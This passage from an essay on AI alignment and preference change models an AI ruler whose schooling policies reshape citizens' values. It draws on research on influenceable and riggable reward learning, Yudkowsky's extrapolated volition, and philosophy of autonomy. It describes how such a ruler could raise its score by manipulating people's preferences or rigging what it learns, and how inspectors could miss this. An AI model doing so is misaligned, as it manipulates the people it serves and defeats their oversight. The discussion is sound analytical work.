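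Had A started with 48%, B would have chosen the curriculum and A would have fallen to 24%, 12% and then 6%. A difference of four points in the first count grows to 88 points in three generations. Under majority rule, the dial stays at 100 throughout A's rise, so the law doesn't change, but it becomes much harder to reverse. When A has 52%, reversing the law requires a little over 2% of adults to change their minds. At 94%, it requires more than 44%.

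The evidence suggests that real curricula win over far fewer than half of the other side's children. With the earlier figures, in which parents on both sides have a transmission rate of 0.2 and a tenth of the remaining children follow the curriculum, the schools win over 8% of B's children in each generation. A's share then rises from 52% to 55.8%, 59.4% and 62.6% over three generations, and reaches 94% after 25. B's parents could hold their 48% by raising their transmission rate to about 0.34 while A's stayed at 0.2. That rate is slightly above the plausible range for political opinions in ordinary families, but a closed community could reach it easily, so the loop is most dangerous to minorities that don't organise.

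A ruler that averaged preferences about the curriculum might avoid the loop. Suppose it gave A's view 52% of the lessons and B's view 48%, and children adopted the other side's view in proportion to its lesson time. If a full timetable of one view would convert half of the other side's children, A would gain about 12.5 percentage points from B's families and lose the same amount from its own, so the shares wouldn't change. This depends on exact proportionality, so the majority would still grow if children were drawn to the more common view by more than its share of the lessons, perhaps because they want to fit in. Some decisions about schools also can't be averaged, such as whether boys and girls share a classroom.

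B would do worst under a ruler that averaged preferences about the day of rest but let the majority choose the curriculum. The dial would then move from 52 to 76, 88 and 94, taking the law further from B's preference as B's numbers fell.

### Why honest measurement would not reveal it

The children who change sides really do hold their new view, so the ruler's report that agreement has grown from 52% to 94% is true. An inspector who compared the ruler's records with what each citizen wanted would find that they matched. If the inspector asked citizens whether they approved of their schooling, most would probably say yes, because it taught them what they now believe.

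The inspector would need the old records and an estimate of what B's children would have wanted after different lessons to notice the loop. Even these wouldn't show whether anything had gone wrong, because growing agreement can mean either that children have learned something or that nobody has let them hear the other side. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000 and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Schools presumably helped to change such attitudes, and few people now regret the change.

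The loop also requires that children could have turned out differently. If their adult values were already hidden in them, schools would only reveal those values. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that they aren't, using the example of a child who finds all violence appalling. The child might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Both are reasonable developments of the same feeling, and which one happens depends partly on the child's experiences and the ideas the child meets. If Ammann is right, a ruler can't defend its curriculum as bringing out what children really want, because on many questions there is not yet a settled answer about what they want.

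A model from Google DeepMind shows how an AI can agree closely with people while both drift away from their surroundings. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every person an AI assistant that keeps a running record of that person's values and pulls him or her gently towards the record. Circumstances, meanwhile, change at a steady speed v, and some set of values would suit them best. In the long run, two gaps settle at

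gap between the person and the AI's record = v / λ

gap between the person and the circumstances = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where λ is how fast the AI updates its record, α is how strongly it pulls the person towards the record, and w is how fast people learn from circumstances by themselves.

The first gap doesn't depend on α, the strength of the pull. With the paper's default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), it is 0.02, while the second gap is 0.04 with no pull, 0.08 at the default pull of 0.1, and 0.24 at a pull of 0.5. An inspector who measured only how well the AI knew its user would give all three cases the same mark. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap" because people in the model use the first gap to decide how much to rely on the AI.

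The model describes adults with AI assistants rather than pupils, and its assumption that one set of values fits the circumstances best is hard to apply to religious duties. In the model, much of the lag comes from an out-of-date record, so an AI that updates faster does less harm. Faster updating would not reduce the past's influence on the new generation under the ruler, because the ruler's record is already up to date and that influence comes through the curriculum.

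Even the first count may depend on how the ruler words its question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. In a well-known experiment, people thought better of a medical treatment when researchers described the same results as survival rates rather than death rates. With citizens split 52 to 48, the wording of the ruler's first question about schools could decide which group chooses the curriculum, and so influence what the next citizens prefer.

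### What the ruler gains when children agree

So far the ruler has only done what citizens asked, but it may also have its own reason to want children to agree. Suppose its designers score it by the proportion of citizens who get the policy they want. At a 52 to 48 split, majority rule satisfies 52%, and no other rule satisfies more. If every school taught the same view and every child adopted it, the ruler would satisfy everyone. Its score would rise by 48 percentage points, even though nobody's shops, trains or holidays had improved.

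The averaging rule doesn't remove this incentive. With the dial at 52, members of A are 48 points from what they want and members of B are 52 points away, so the average distance is about 50 points. Under majority rule, the average distance is 48 points. Uniform schooling reduces it to zero under either rule.

The score does not favour the majority's view. If closing the shops is expensive, the ruler does best by teaching every child to want them open, as the minority does. Wherever satisfying people costs money, the ruler has an incentive to teach children to want less. A generation that expects a hospital within an hour's drive is cheaper to satisfy than one that expects a hospital within ten minutes. The ruler's interest may therefore conflict with the majority's loop, and if the majority trusts the ruler with the details of the curriculum, its own children could come to hold the minority's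 view.

A ruler could act on this incentive even if citizens formally chose what schools taught. It would probably draft the options, write the textbooks and train the teachers, and it would know better than anyone which lessons changed minds. Russell, who wants machines to have no such incentive, co-authored the most thorough attempt to work out what that would require.

### Carroll and colleagues on preferences that an AI can change

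*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a machine making decisions. The world is in some state, the machine acts, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The machine looks for the way of acting that has the highest expected total reward.

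Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the person may score the same event well before a change and badly afterwards. Sometimes one way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach. When none is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose which θ's reward function to use.

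In the main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob now scores that material −100 and being left alone 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score the material 100 and being left alone −100. Suppose the AI adds up the score Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20, while showing him the material earns −100 and then 100, for a total of zero. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him the material earns 100. An AI that plans three steps ahead will therefore change Bob, even though he starts out strongly opposed.

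A theorem in the paper covers a wider range of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other can't be undone. An AI that adds up scores as they come and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the long-run average score afterward is higher than any average it could achieve without the change.

Carroll and colleagues prove this for an individual, but they suggest that the reward functions could also represent a group's combined preferences. On that reading, the day-of-rest society scores 52 when divided and 100 when uniform. Suppose that reforming the schools angers so many parents that the ruler loses 10 points a year for 20 years, after which the uniform generation takes over all at once. The ruler loses 200 points in total and then gains 48 extra points a year, so it makes up the loss early in the 25th year. It would therefore reform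 the schools if it planned 25 years ahead, but not if it planned only 20.

Restricting the ruler to short-term planning isn't a safe remedy. A ruler that planned only a year ahead would have no reason to reshape children to raise later scores, but it would also have no reason to teach them to read. Carroll and colleagues also show that some harmful influence brings immediate rewards. Clickbait, for example, gets attention now but damages trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

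They compare eight notions of alignment, each of which uses a different set of preferences to judge what the AI does.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that judge the AI | Effect on influence, and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often rewards influence, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards influence most, since earlier objections count for nothing |
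| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences, leave people unhappy later, and still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the AI must leave their natural course unchanged | Prevents influence, but may allow the AI to do almost nothing |
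| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still lead people away from that set |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Allows only what none of them rates as worse than inaction, which may be nothing |

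An AI could serve someone's starting preferences by changing them, odd as that seems. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his starting preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Some of these notions are harder to apply to children. Unlike Bob, a newborn has no opinions about shop hours for the AI to change. "Initial" preferences would in practice have to be those of the parents' generation, and a ruler that followed them would let the old govern the young indefinitely. Final reward is even worse for schools because it would rate a curriculum by its graduates' preferences, so the more completely the curriculum had persuaded them, the higher it would score.

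ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, is more promising for schools than its caution suggests. It would allow a lesson only if the lesson is at least as good as inaction from the viewpoint of every adult the child might become. Reading and arithmetic would probably pass, because a girl will be glad of them whether she ends up in A or B. A lesson meant to recruit her to A would fail, because she would object to it if she ended up in B. But the Konrads would also object to a shared classroom, and if their daughter might come to agree with them, ParetoUD could rule out compulsory school as well.

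"Inaction" is also hard to define for a ruler that already runs the schools. Closing them would leave children entirely to their parents, which is hardly neutral. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline of doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution where it is.

They add an example that makes a purely mathematical solution unlikely. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Her scores and possible changes are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to encourage Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Nor can it distinguish a good school from an indoctrinating one if both leave their pupils grateful. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which treats alignment as governing how people's preferences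 develop, accordingly adds conditions about the process. People should endorse the changes on reflection, the changes should rest on sound information, and manipulation should be limited. The 94% might well endorse their schooling on reflection, so preventing indoctrination would depend mainly on the other two conditions.

### Choosing which parent to ask

A ruler that is still learning what people want can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. The child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

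Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's own actions can change what it should expect to learn. If each answer is equally likely from either parent, the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the expected result, so the process is unriggable. The strongest condition is that the process be "uninfluenceable", meaning that what the learner discovers depends only on facts its actions can't alter. If the parents always agree, for example, the child will get the same answer whichever parent it asks.

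A learner that can rig the process may act against every goal it is considering. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 point from asking the father, although the penalty makes her the worse parent to ask by either career's standard. The researchers also found the reverse problem in a small simulated world. When both parents would say doctor, the learner avoided them, stayed officially undecided and went for the banker's money. This earned it 4.9 by its own scoring and −0.1 by the standard it would have learned from asking.

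A ruler that sets the curriculum and later consults the graduates has much more power than this child, since it raises the people who will answer. If it knows which curriculum produces citizens who want something easy to provide and which produces citizens who want something hard to provide, it can choose their answer twenty years in advance. It might also delay consulting people whose wishes would be hard to meet.

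A ruler can leave the overall balance of opinion unchanged and still shape citizens' preferences to make them easier to satisfy, so checking the balance isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose goal depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now achieves its goal by losing, which is much easier. A ruler could do something loosely similar with two districts. If a day of rest were easy to provide in the north and hard to provide in the south, the ruler could teach northern children to want one and southern children not to, without changing the national totals.

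The paper's remedy is to tie the agent's goal to something the agent can't affect. An agent told to pursue whatever goal people will write in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. It would gain nothing by forging the note if it were told instead to pursue the goal they would have written had they never switched it on. A ruler built this way would follow the preferences citizens would have had if it had never influenced their schooling, so it would gain nothing by changing what real children come to prefer.

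The remedy becomes harder to apply with each generation. After a year, the ruler could reasonably estimate what people would have wanted without it. After sixty years, it would have to estimate the wishes of a society with different marriages and different children, whose schools somebody else would have run, probably with a curriculum that some majority preferred. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that designers would have to settle much in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Citizens may therefore have to choose between a ruler they can correct and one that has no reason to influence their corrections.

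### Would a good AI refuse?

One writer on AI safety considers an advanced AI that follows human values in a world where technology makes those values easy to change. The writer compares it to a self-driving car programmed to drive wherever a weather vane on its front points. The car's own movement affects the air around the vane, so its route may have little to do with where anyone wanted to go.

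Besides schools, the writer worries about persuasive media, drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants. In the school loop, one group's values take over and stay, but two-way influence between people and a powerful AI could also make values cycle or drift without limit. Even if a majority approved every step, the final values could be ones that everybody at the beginning would have rejected. The writer guesses, without a model, that the chance of something like this is roughly 50%.

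Readers objected that a truly aligned AI would foresee this and, knowing that people are unsure what they want, wouldn't simply go along with whatever they said at each moment. One reader found it absurd that a highly intelligent system would see human values drifting towards something worthless and let it happen. The reader suggested that it could at least cure diseases, set up protection against other dangerous AI systems and switch itself off. The writer replied that the AI would be serving the people alive at the time, who would have approved the latest change, and that siding with the first generation against them would lock in old values.

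The objection is right that a ruler able to teach half of B's children to change their minds could foresee that 52% would become 94%. But it would also need a reason to treat that outcome as bad. If its only purpose is to satisfy the preferences it finds, 94% agreement looks like success. A ruler that refused to teach them this way would be following some further principle, such as fairness to the minority or respect for children's independence, and its designers would have had to give it that principle or a way of arriving at it.

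Citizens might supply the reason. The ruler could ask A's members whether they would still choose their curriculum after seeing the forecast. If members making up three of A's 52 percentage points thought it unfair to win by teaching the other side's children, a majority would favor different schools. A ruler that asked only what schools should teach, without showing citizens the forecast, might never discover this. Once A's share reached 94%, members making up 45 percentage points would have to object to produce the same result, and they would have grown up with the curriculum they had to reject.

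### Yudkowsky's 80% and 20%

Extrapolated preferences should depend less on what school taught people to say, but Yudkowsky did not think using them guaranteed a good result. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considers the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to care about fairness and kindness. The other 80% might allow anyone with a powerful enough computer to create innocent beings and torture them. They might exclude the 20% from the count, or ensure that the 20% "also grew into selfish bastards". He calls this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

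The last of these outcomes resembles the school loop, with the majority deciding what sort of people the minority will become. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely because the wish to be a better person seems to exist in every culture, though he called his own evidence for that worthless. He still refused to forbid the outcome in advance. An extra rule would make the system more complicated and so more likely to contain an error. It might also forbid something that made more sense than the rule's author realised. Programmers who adjusted the procedure until it gave the answers they liked would also be replacing humanity's will with their own.

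When a correspondent said that some rights should hold whatever the majority wants, Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn of such rights only from people who believe in them. He argued that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would impose their own beliefs on everyone else, and he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten. If al-Qaeda programmers were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid mistakes, he would advise them not to write in their own moral certainties, so he thought he should not write in his. The argument has some force for schools, since a member of B would give the same advice to designers who all belonged to A, but leaving out a bill of rights isn't neutral when one side already has a majority.

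Yudkowsky also saw children as a reason to give the majority some power over how others develop. If an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes from the infant's mind alone, it might produce a strange "super-infant" that never became a recognisable person. He guessed that 95% of humanity would want babies to grow into human adults, and he was willing to let that wish override whatever the infant's own mind implied. This is hard to disagree with, but if the procedure lets 95% decide that babies should grow up human, nothing obvious in it stops 80% from deciding that the other children should grow up selfish.

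Yudkowsky's wish to keep unpredictable options open could protect minorities, since a child's values are among the least predictable things about a society. Making actions easier to block than to carry out could also have helped the 20%. But later in the same essay, he decided that such rules belonged in the starting procedure only if they didn't make that procedure too hard to improve.

The remaining safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome before the AI took over and could only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky allowed programmers to stop the AI but not to steer it. He also warned that any distant future, even a good one, would contain something that horrified whoever saw it. A judge who saw the forecast of 94% would have to decide whether B's grandchildren had been persuaded or merely denied an alternative, and a judge from A might well answer differently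 from a judge from B.

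## Whether preferences formed under someone else's control should count in full

A Last Judge who decided that the schools had denied B's grandchildren an alternative could only stop the AI. An AI ruler already in power could take the milder step of giving some citizens' preferences less weight, on the ground that someone else had too much control over how those preferences formed.

Suppose Ruth, who is 30, belongs to group A in the day-of-rest society. She grew up in a closed community, where her parents chose her books and friends and took her out of school at 14. She married there, has three children and says she wouldn't want any other life. She wants the dial at 100. She also sees no need for a clinic closer than the current one, which is two hours away, because the women she knows have always managed. Nobody is pressuring her to say so, and a ruler that could read her mind would find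 that she means it.

### Ruth at six and at 30

How much Ruth's wishes should have counted when she was six is a separate and easier question. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) treats young children's rights as protecting their interests, whereas adults' rights depend on consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without her consent violates her right to personal security, but a surgeon who operates on a four-year-old does not violate that right if the operation is best for the child. On this view, a young child's wishes matter mainly as evidence of what is good for her.

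Dailey and Rosenbury, writing about children and the law, give more weight to childhood itself, because a child's life is more than preparation for an adult one. They want the law to support children's ties with other children and with adults besides their parents, expose children to new ideas, and give them some part in civic life. If Ruth at six wanted to keep playing with a girl from outside the community, that wish mattered because losing her friend would have hurt her then, whatever she thinks about it now.

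Neither argument requires giving a six-year-old an equal say over the law. Making children wait for an equal say is also much easier to defend than discounting adults' preferences. Every citizen waits the same number of years, nobody has to judge anyone's upbringing, and the wait ends. If a ruler discounted Ruth's preferences at 30 because of her childhood, she could not expect them to count in full at any later age.

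What Ruth wanted as a child gives the ruler little reason to discount what she wants now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) asks which of a person's past, present and future values should guide a decision when they differ. In one example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest completely and committed herself to physics. She then receives offers from a band and a university on the same day. Few people would say she should join the band because she used to want to, and what Ruth wanted at six should count no more than Blandine's old wishes do. Ruth's parents also influenced those early wishes.

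Another of Pettigrew's examples is closer to what is troubling about Ruth's case. Aneri is choosing between police work and a job in conservation. Police work would frustrate her now, but she expects it to make her value conformity more, until it suited her slightly better than conservation would today. Unlike Ruth, whose parents made the choice that shaped her, Aneri is making this choice herself.

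A preference can count towards a person's welfare or towards her say in collective decisions. Ruth's lack of interest in a clinic bears on her welfare, because a ruler trying to make her life go well has to decide whether to believe her. Her preference about the dial is part of her say, because it helps set a law for everyone. Democracies mostly keep the two separate. A doctor may doubt that a patient knows what is good for her without concluding that her vote should count for less. A ruler that works by satisfying preferences has a single record of what Ruth wants and would use it for both purposes.

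### Counting every adult equally

The simplest rule is to count Ruth's preferences in full, however she was raised. One argument for it is that other people help to form everyone's preferences. Claire, also 30, had an upbringing that worries hardly anybody. She grew up in a city where the shops never close, her parents and most of her friends are atheists, and she wants the dial at 0. She didn't choose her parents or her city, and she has never spent a day among people who keep a day of rest. A ruler that discounted every preference other people had helped to form would have to discount Claire's too, and everybody else's.

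Claire could at least have found a defence of the day of rest in her school library, whereas Ruth's school had no book against it. Upbringings differ in how much they control children, but the comparison shows that influence alone can't justify discounting a preference. Someone would have to decide how much control is too much, and that decision would give them power over the result.

Yudkowsky considered a similar scheme, in which an AI would give more weight to wiser and kinder people. He strongly disliked it because it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and he thought programmers who wrote in their own criteria of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. Defining a free upbringing would carry the same risk. Examiners from each group could honestly find that the other group's citizens had grown up badly, because group B might look for open libraries and mixed friendships, and group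 A for parents who had time for their children and a childhood without advertising.

Women have particular reason to distrust tests of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a tradition that linked autonomy with the self-sufficient, "self-made" man. If being autonomous means rejecting relationships that many women value, women lose the social and political advantages of being considered autonomous. Ruth talks over every serious decision with her husband and her mother. She might fail a test designed by people who admire independence, even if her judgement was as good as that of someone who decides alone.

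A drawback of counting all preferences equally is that a father who shuts out every rival idea gains as much from his daughter's preference as a father who argues with her honestly. A defender of the rule can accept this and still want to stop the first father, since counting the daughter's preference doesn't mean approving of how she came to hold it. But by the time she is 30, it is too late to stop him, and the preference he instilled counts in full.

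### Discounting preferences with a bad history

Philosophers who would look into Ruth's past often begin with Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who wants some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference: the fox's options, rather than anything about the grapes, explain the change in what he wants. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) recounts that Elster thought this undermines both rationality and autonomy.

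Ruth may have a preference of this kind. Suppose that at 13 she wanted to be a nurse, learned that girls in her community never become nurses, and by 15 thought nursing unfit for a decent woman. A ruler would have some reason to doubt that her low opinion of nursing reflects what would suit her.

But people also adjust to narrow options on purpose. If Ruth had seen at 15 that she would never be a nurse and set out to find satisfaction in teaching small children, the same obstacle would have changed what she wanted. Elster considers this character planning harmless or even good for autonomy. Colburn argues that Elster never satisfactorily distinguishes it from the fox's reasoning. Both processes have causes, so causation can't be the difference. An unconscious process isn't enough to discredit a preference either, because people don't consciously decide to become hungry or tired, and nobody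 distrusts their wish for food or sleep.

A third possibility is that a preference is suspect if it conflicts with what the person wants to want. Colburn challenges this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she wanted to. Her upbringing gave her the wish to be more obedient, and her reluctance may be the more independent of the two.

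Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, which means that the person cannot be aware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he admitted that he believes it because he can't reach them. Planning one's character is different because the person knows what she is doing.

Colburn's standard would count against Ruth's opinion of nursing, but probably not against her wish for a day of rest. Her parents told her every week what they were teaching her and why, and she can say without embarrassment that she keeps the day because they taught her to. Claire's liking for open shops might fare worse if it comes partly from covert influence, such as advertising that works only as long as she doesn't notice it. A ruler that adopted the standard to discount preferences formed in closed communities could end up discounting many shoppers'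 preferences too.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman proposes that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if she would disown it on learning how she came to have it. In his example, a revolutionary discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and that she had suppressed the memory. If she would now reject the cause, her autonomy is clearly in doubt. Mild regret isn't enough. She would have to feel the trait as something like an outside force and want to be rid of it.

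Christman's earlier version of the test, from 1991, applied to the process instead of the result. As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, it requires that the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. The two versions can give opposite answers about Ruth. Suppose she learns that her parents burned letters from an aunt who had left the community. She is furious, and sure that she would have fought them at 12 if she had known. She could then fail the older version, but she passes the newer one if she still wants the life she has, because Christman allows that a person may think her upbringing too restrictive and still accept how she turned out.

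A thorough enough upbringing might produce a daughter who passes Christman's test. If Ruth's parents also taught her that burning an apostate's letters is an act of love, she won't even be angry. Christman anticipates this problem and rules out reflection under influences that guarantee its outcome. His examples include drugs, intimidation, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions.

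That condition deals with the worry, but it changes what the ruler is testing. If Ruth's schooling was bad enough, her approval of it proves nothing, and the ruler is judging the school rather than her opinion of it. Presumably only her disapproval would carry any weight, since she would have reached it despite everything she had learned.

A ruler couldn't settle the matter by analysing the concept of autonomy. Khader (2020) points out that feminist philosophers have different intuitions about autonomy under oppression, so analysis won't make them agree. Some judge that a woman who reflectively endorses wives' submission can be autonomous, and others disagree. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* reports that much of the debate concerns Marina Oshana's "Taliban woman", who lives in Afghanistan before 2001 and has embraced her subordinate place. To discount Ruth's preferences,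 the ruler would have to take a side in a dispute that remains unresolved among people who have studied such cases for decades.

A discount may also harm the person it is meant to help. If Ruth's community wronged her by cutting short her education, the ruler would harm her again by reducing her influence over the law. A defender of the discount could reply that the opinion Ruth expresses is really her parents', and that counting it in full would reward them for what they did.

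The reply works well for the kidnapped revolutionary, at least until she learns the truth. It is less convincing for a woman of 30 who has lived by her convictions for half her life and has her own reasons for them, such as having a husband who is home only one day a week. The ruler could assess her preferences one at a time, as Christman's test does with traits, and might set aside her view of nursing but count the rest. That would reduce the injury, but the preferences the ruler is most likely to suspect are the ones on which Ruth and Claire disagree.

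### Counting what Ruth would want after reflection

An AI ruler that followed Yudkowsky's model would estimate what Ruth would want if she knew more and had thought for longer, and would do the same for Claire. It would not need to decide whether Ruth had a bad childhood. Yudkowsky offered this as the alternative to giving wise people more weight. He argued that if even the best people might not be good enough, the AI should extrapolate what everyone would want.

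This approach can correct mistakes without accusing anyone's parents. Ruth may want the dial at 100 because she believes open shops force every shop worker to work seven days a week. If the law already guarantees them two days off, she might settle for 60 once she learns that. Claire might move up from 0 if she learned how rarely shop workers get the same days off as their children.

Yudkowsky classifies such estimates by their distance from the person as they are now. At a short distance, people would readily agree with the result if somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. The correction about shop workers is a short step for Ruth. A forecast that she would lose her faith after ten years of study is at least a medium one. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more hesitant to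 act on an estimate the further it had to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky says an extrapolation of someone's preferences must start "from the foothills of your current self". He would also let people's own wishes determine which of their desires the AI takes into account. Ruth's parents taught her that doubt is a temptation and that she should take it to an elder, while Claire's teachers told her to look for the best case on the other side. If the AI asked Ruth which parts of her mind should guide her reflection, she might leave out her doubts. Upbringing shapes how people reflect as well as what they believe, so Ruth and Claire might each reflect for a century in their own way and end up where they began.

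Starting earlier doesn't solve this. Suppose the ruler simulates Ruth's life many times, and she always ends up wanting the dial set to either 100 or 0.

| Where the simulation starts | Runs in which she wants 100 | Her average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 30, with more information | 90% | 90 |
| Ruth at 14, with the schooling she missed | 60% | 60 |
| A newborn in a family picked at random from the whole society | 40% | 40 |

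The last figure is group A's share of adults. Leaving genes aside, the ruler would get the same 40 for Claire and every other citizen, so it would remove the effect of Ruth's upbringing by no longer consulting Ruth. Any later starting age keeps something of her and something of what her parents did, so whoever chooses that age has a good deal of control over her answer.

Two features of Yudkowsky's proposal would help. The simulated Ruth would meet Claire and others like her, and the AI would leave options open if plausible routes led to different answers. But the AI would find the disagreement between 90, 60 and 40 only if it tried several starting points, and somebody would have to decide which of those are plausible.

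With children, the AI cannot avoid choosing a starting point. Yudkowsky suggested that humankind might require a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding where to go next. If that means waiting until children grow up to listen to them, it is close to an ordinary voting age. But if the AI is supposed to simulate the child growing up, the suggestion leaves out who raises the child in the meantime. If the AI simulates Ruth's real parents, it will probably predict the real Ruth, and if it simulates other parents, it has chosen her upbringing itself.

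A child may also stop objecting to something because she has outgrown it, even if nobody has answered her objection. At six, Ruth may have hated sitting still from dawn to dusk on the day of rest. At 18, she will never have to do it as a small child again, and she may approve of the practice for other people's children. An AI could instead give the six-year-old more knowledge and intelligence without making her older, but this risks producing something like the strange super-infant that worried Yudkowsky.

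He thought today's arrangements for children were open to question. He listed treating six-year-olds as above the age of consent as one of the things about a good future that might shock people now. He also thought later generations might regard sending children to school as a crime.

If the ruler announced that Ruth really wants 60 while she kept asking for 100, it would be making a kind of claim that Yudkowsky distrusted from humans. He wrote that when a man has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow the man's deeper wishes over his protests. He described parents and children as a dangerous exception that society accepts. But he also thought AI calls for different precautions, and he expected people to move to direct voting as their decisions came to match their deeper wishes. Until then, the ruler would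 be treating Ruth much as her parents did when she was a child, and she could not check its estimate of what she wants.

### Judging the upbringing and leaving the preference alone

Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) offers a way to criticise Ruth's parents without discounting Ruth's preferences. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg gives children "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they are old enough to use them. A two-month-old can't walk down a public pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate in advance the baby's right to do so. Similarly, parents who close off key options in religion or occupation violate rights that the child will have as an adult.

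*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) takes *Wisconsin v. Yoder* as a test case for this right because it concerned a teenager's power to decide on her own education. Ruth, who also left school at 14, may have good reason to complain that her right was violated. But the right exists to protect the adult she has become, so it would be perverse to enforce it by reducing her influence. A ruler that followed Feinberg would still count her preference about the dial in full. It could also offer her the schooling she missed and enough money to live elsewhere if she chose, and make sure that her own children stayed at school for longer.

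The clearest case for separating the two judgements is a story that Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, takes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from a famous circus family said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could reasonably have predicted that his son would one day be glad, but Howard thinks that breaking the boy's legs was obviously wrong.

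Howard argues that someone who reasons "you'll be glad I did it" is considering only one possible future. Parents' decisions affect what their child will later value, so they have to consider how the child would feel in every relevant future. A son whose legs had healed straight, or had never been broken, would presumably be glad of that. Ruth may be glad that she left school at 14, but if she had stayed, she would quite possibly be glad of that instead. Her approval therefore can't justify what her parents did, and for the same reason, the approval we imagine she would have given to staying can't show that they were wrong.

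A parent's decision can be hard even when the child would later approve of either choice. Howard's main example is a hearing mother deciding whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, which may work best before the age of three. Howard thinks she may be right to forgo them, although her child's later gladness is a poor argument on its own. People will disagree about whether Ruth's upbringing is more like the mother's decision or the clown's broken legs. Either way, it would be strange to give the clown a smaller say in public affairs because of what his father did to him.

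Judging an upbringing requires a standard, and Millum argues that Feinberg doesn't supply one. If children have a right-in-trust for every choice that adults are free to make, their parents must keep as many options open as possible. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Graeme refuses the sect's offer to baptise his baby daughter for free. He has closed off an option she would have had a right to take as an adult, but hardly anyone would say he has wronged her. A more moderate right to a reasonable range of options is easier to accept, but then other moral arguments have to determine which options matter.

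Millum also finds a gap in the argument. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. A young child cannot yet make autonomous decisions, and the duty to respect her choices when she is grown doesn't by itself forbid others from making some of those choices for her beforehand.

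The number of options isn't a neutral measure either. Claire can choose many careers that Ruth can't, but she can never have the life of someone who has belonged to one close community since birth. Giving Ruth more options outside her community might weaken it so much that her children couldn't have the life she has now.

This approach has more trouble with preferences than with options. Suppose Ruth's parents had sent her to a good high school until 18 and saved for college, but had told her every evening that outsiders lead empty lives. She would have the usual options but want none of them. Millum argues that Feinberg's right couldn't forbid this, because adults have no general right against other people influencing their preferences. For example, a friend may put someone off whisky by explaining that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. It would be wrong for a hypnotist to remove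 the taste for whisky without consent, but the method is what makes it wrong.

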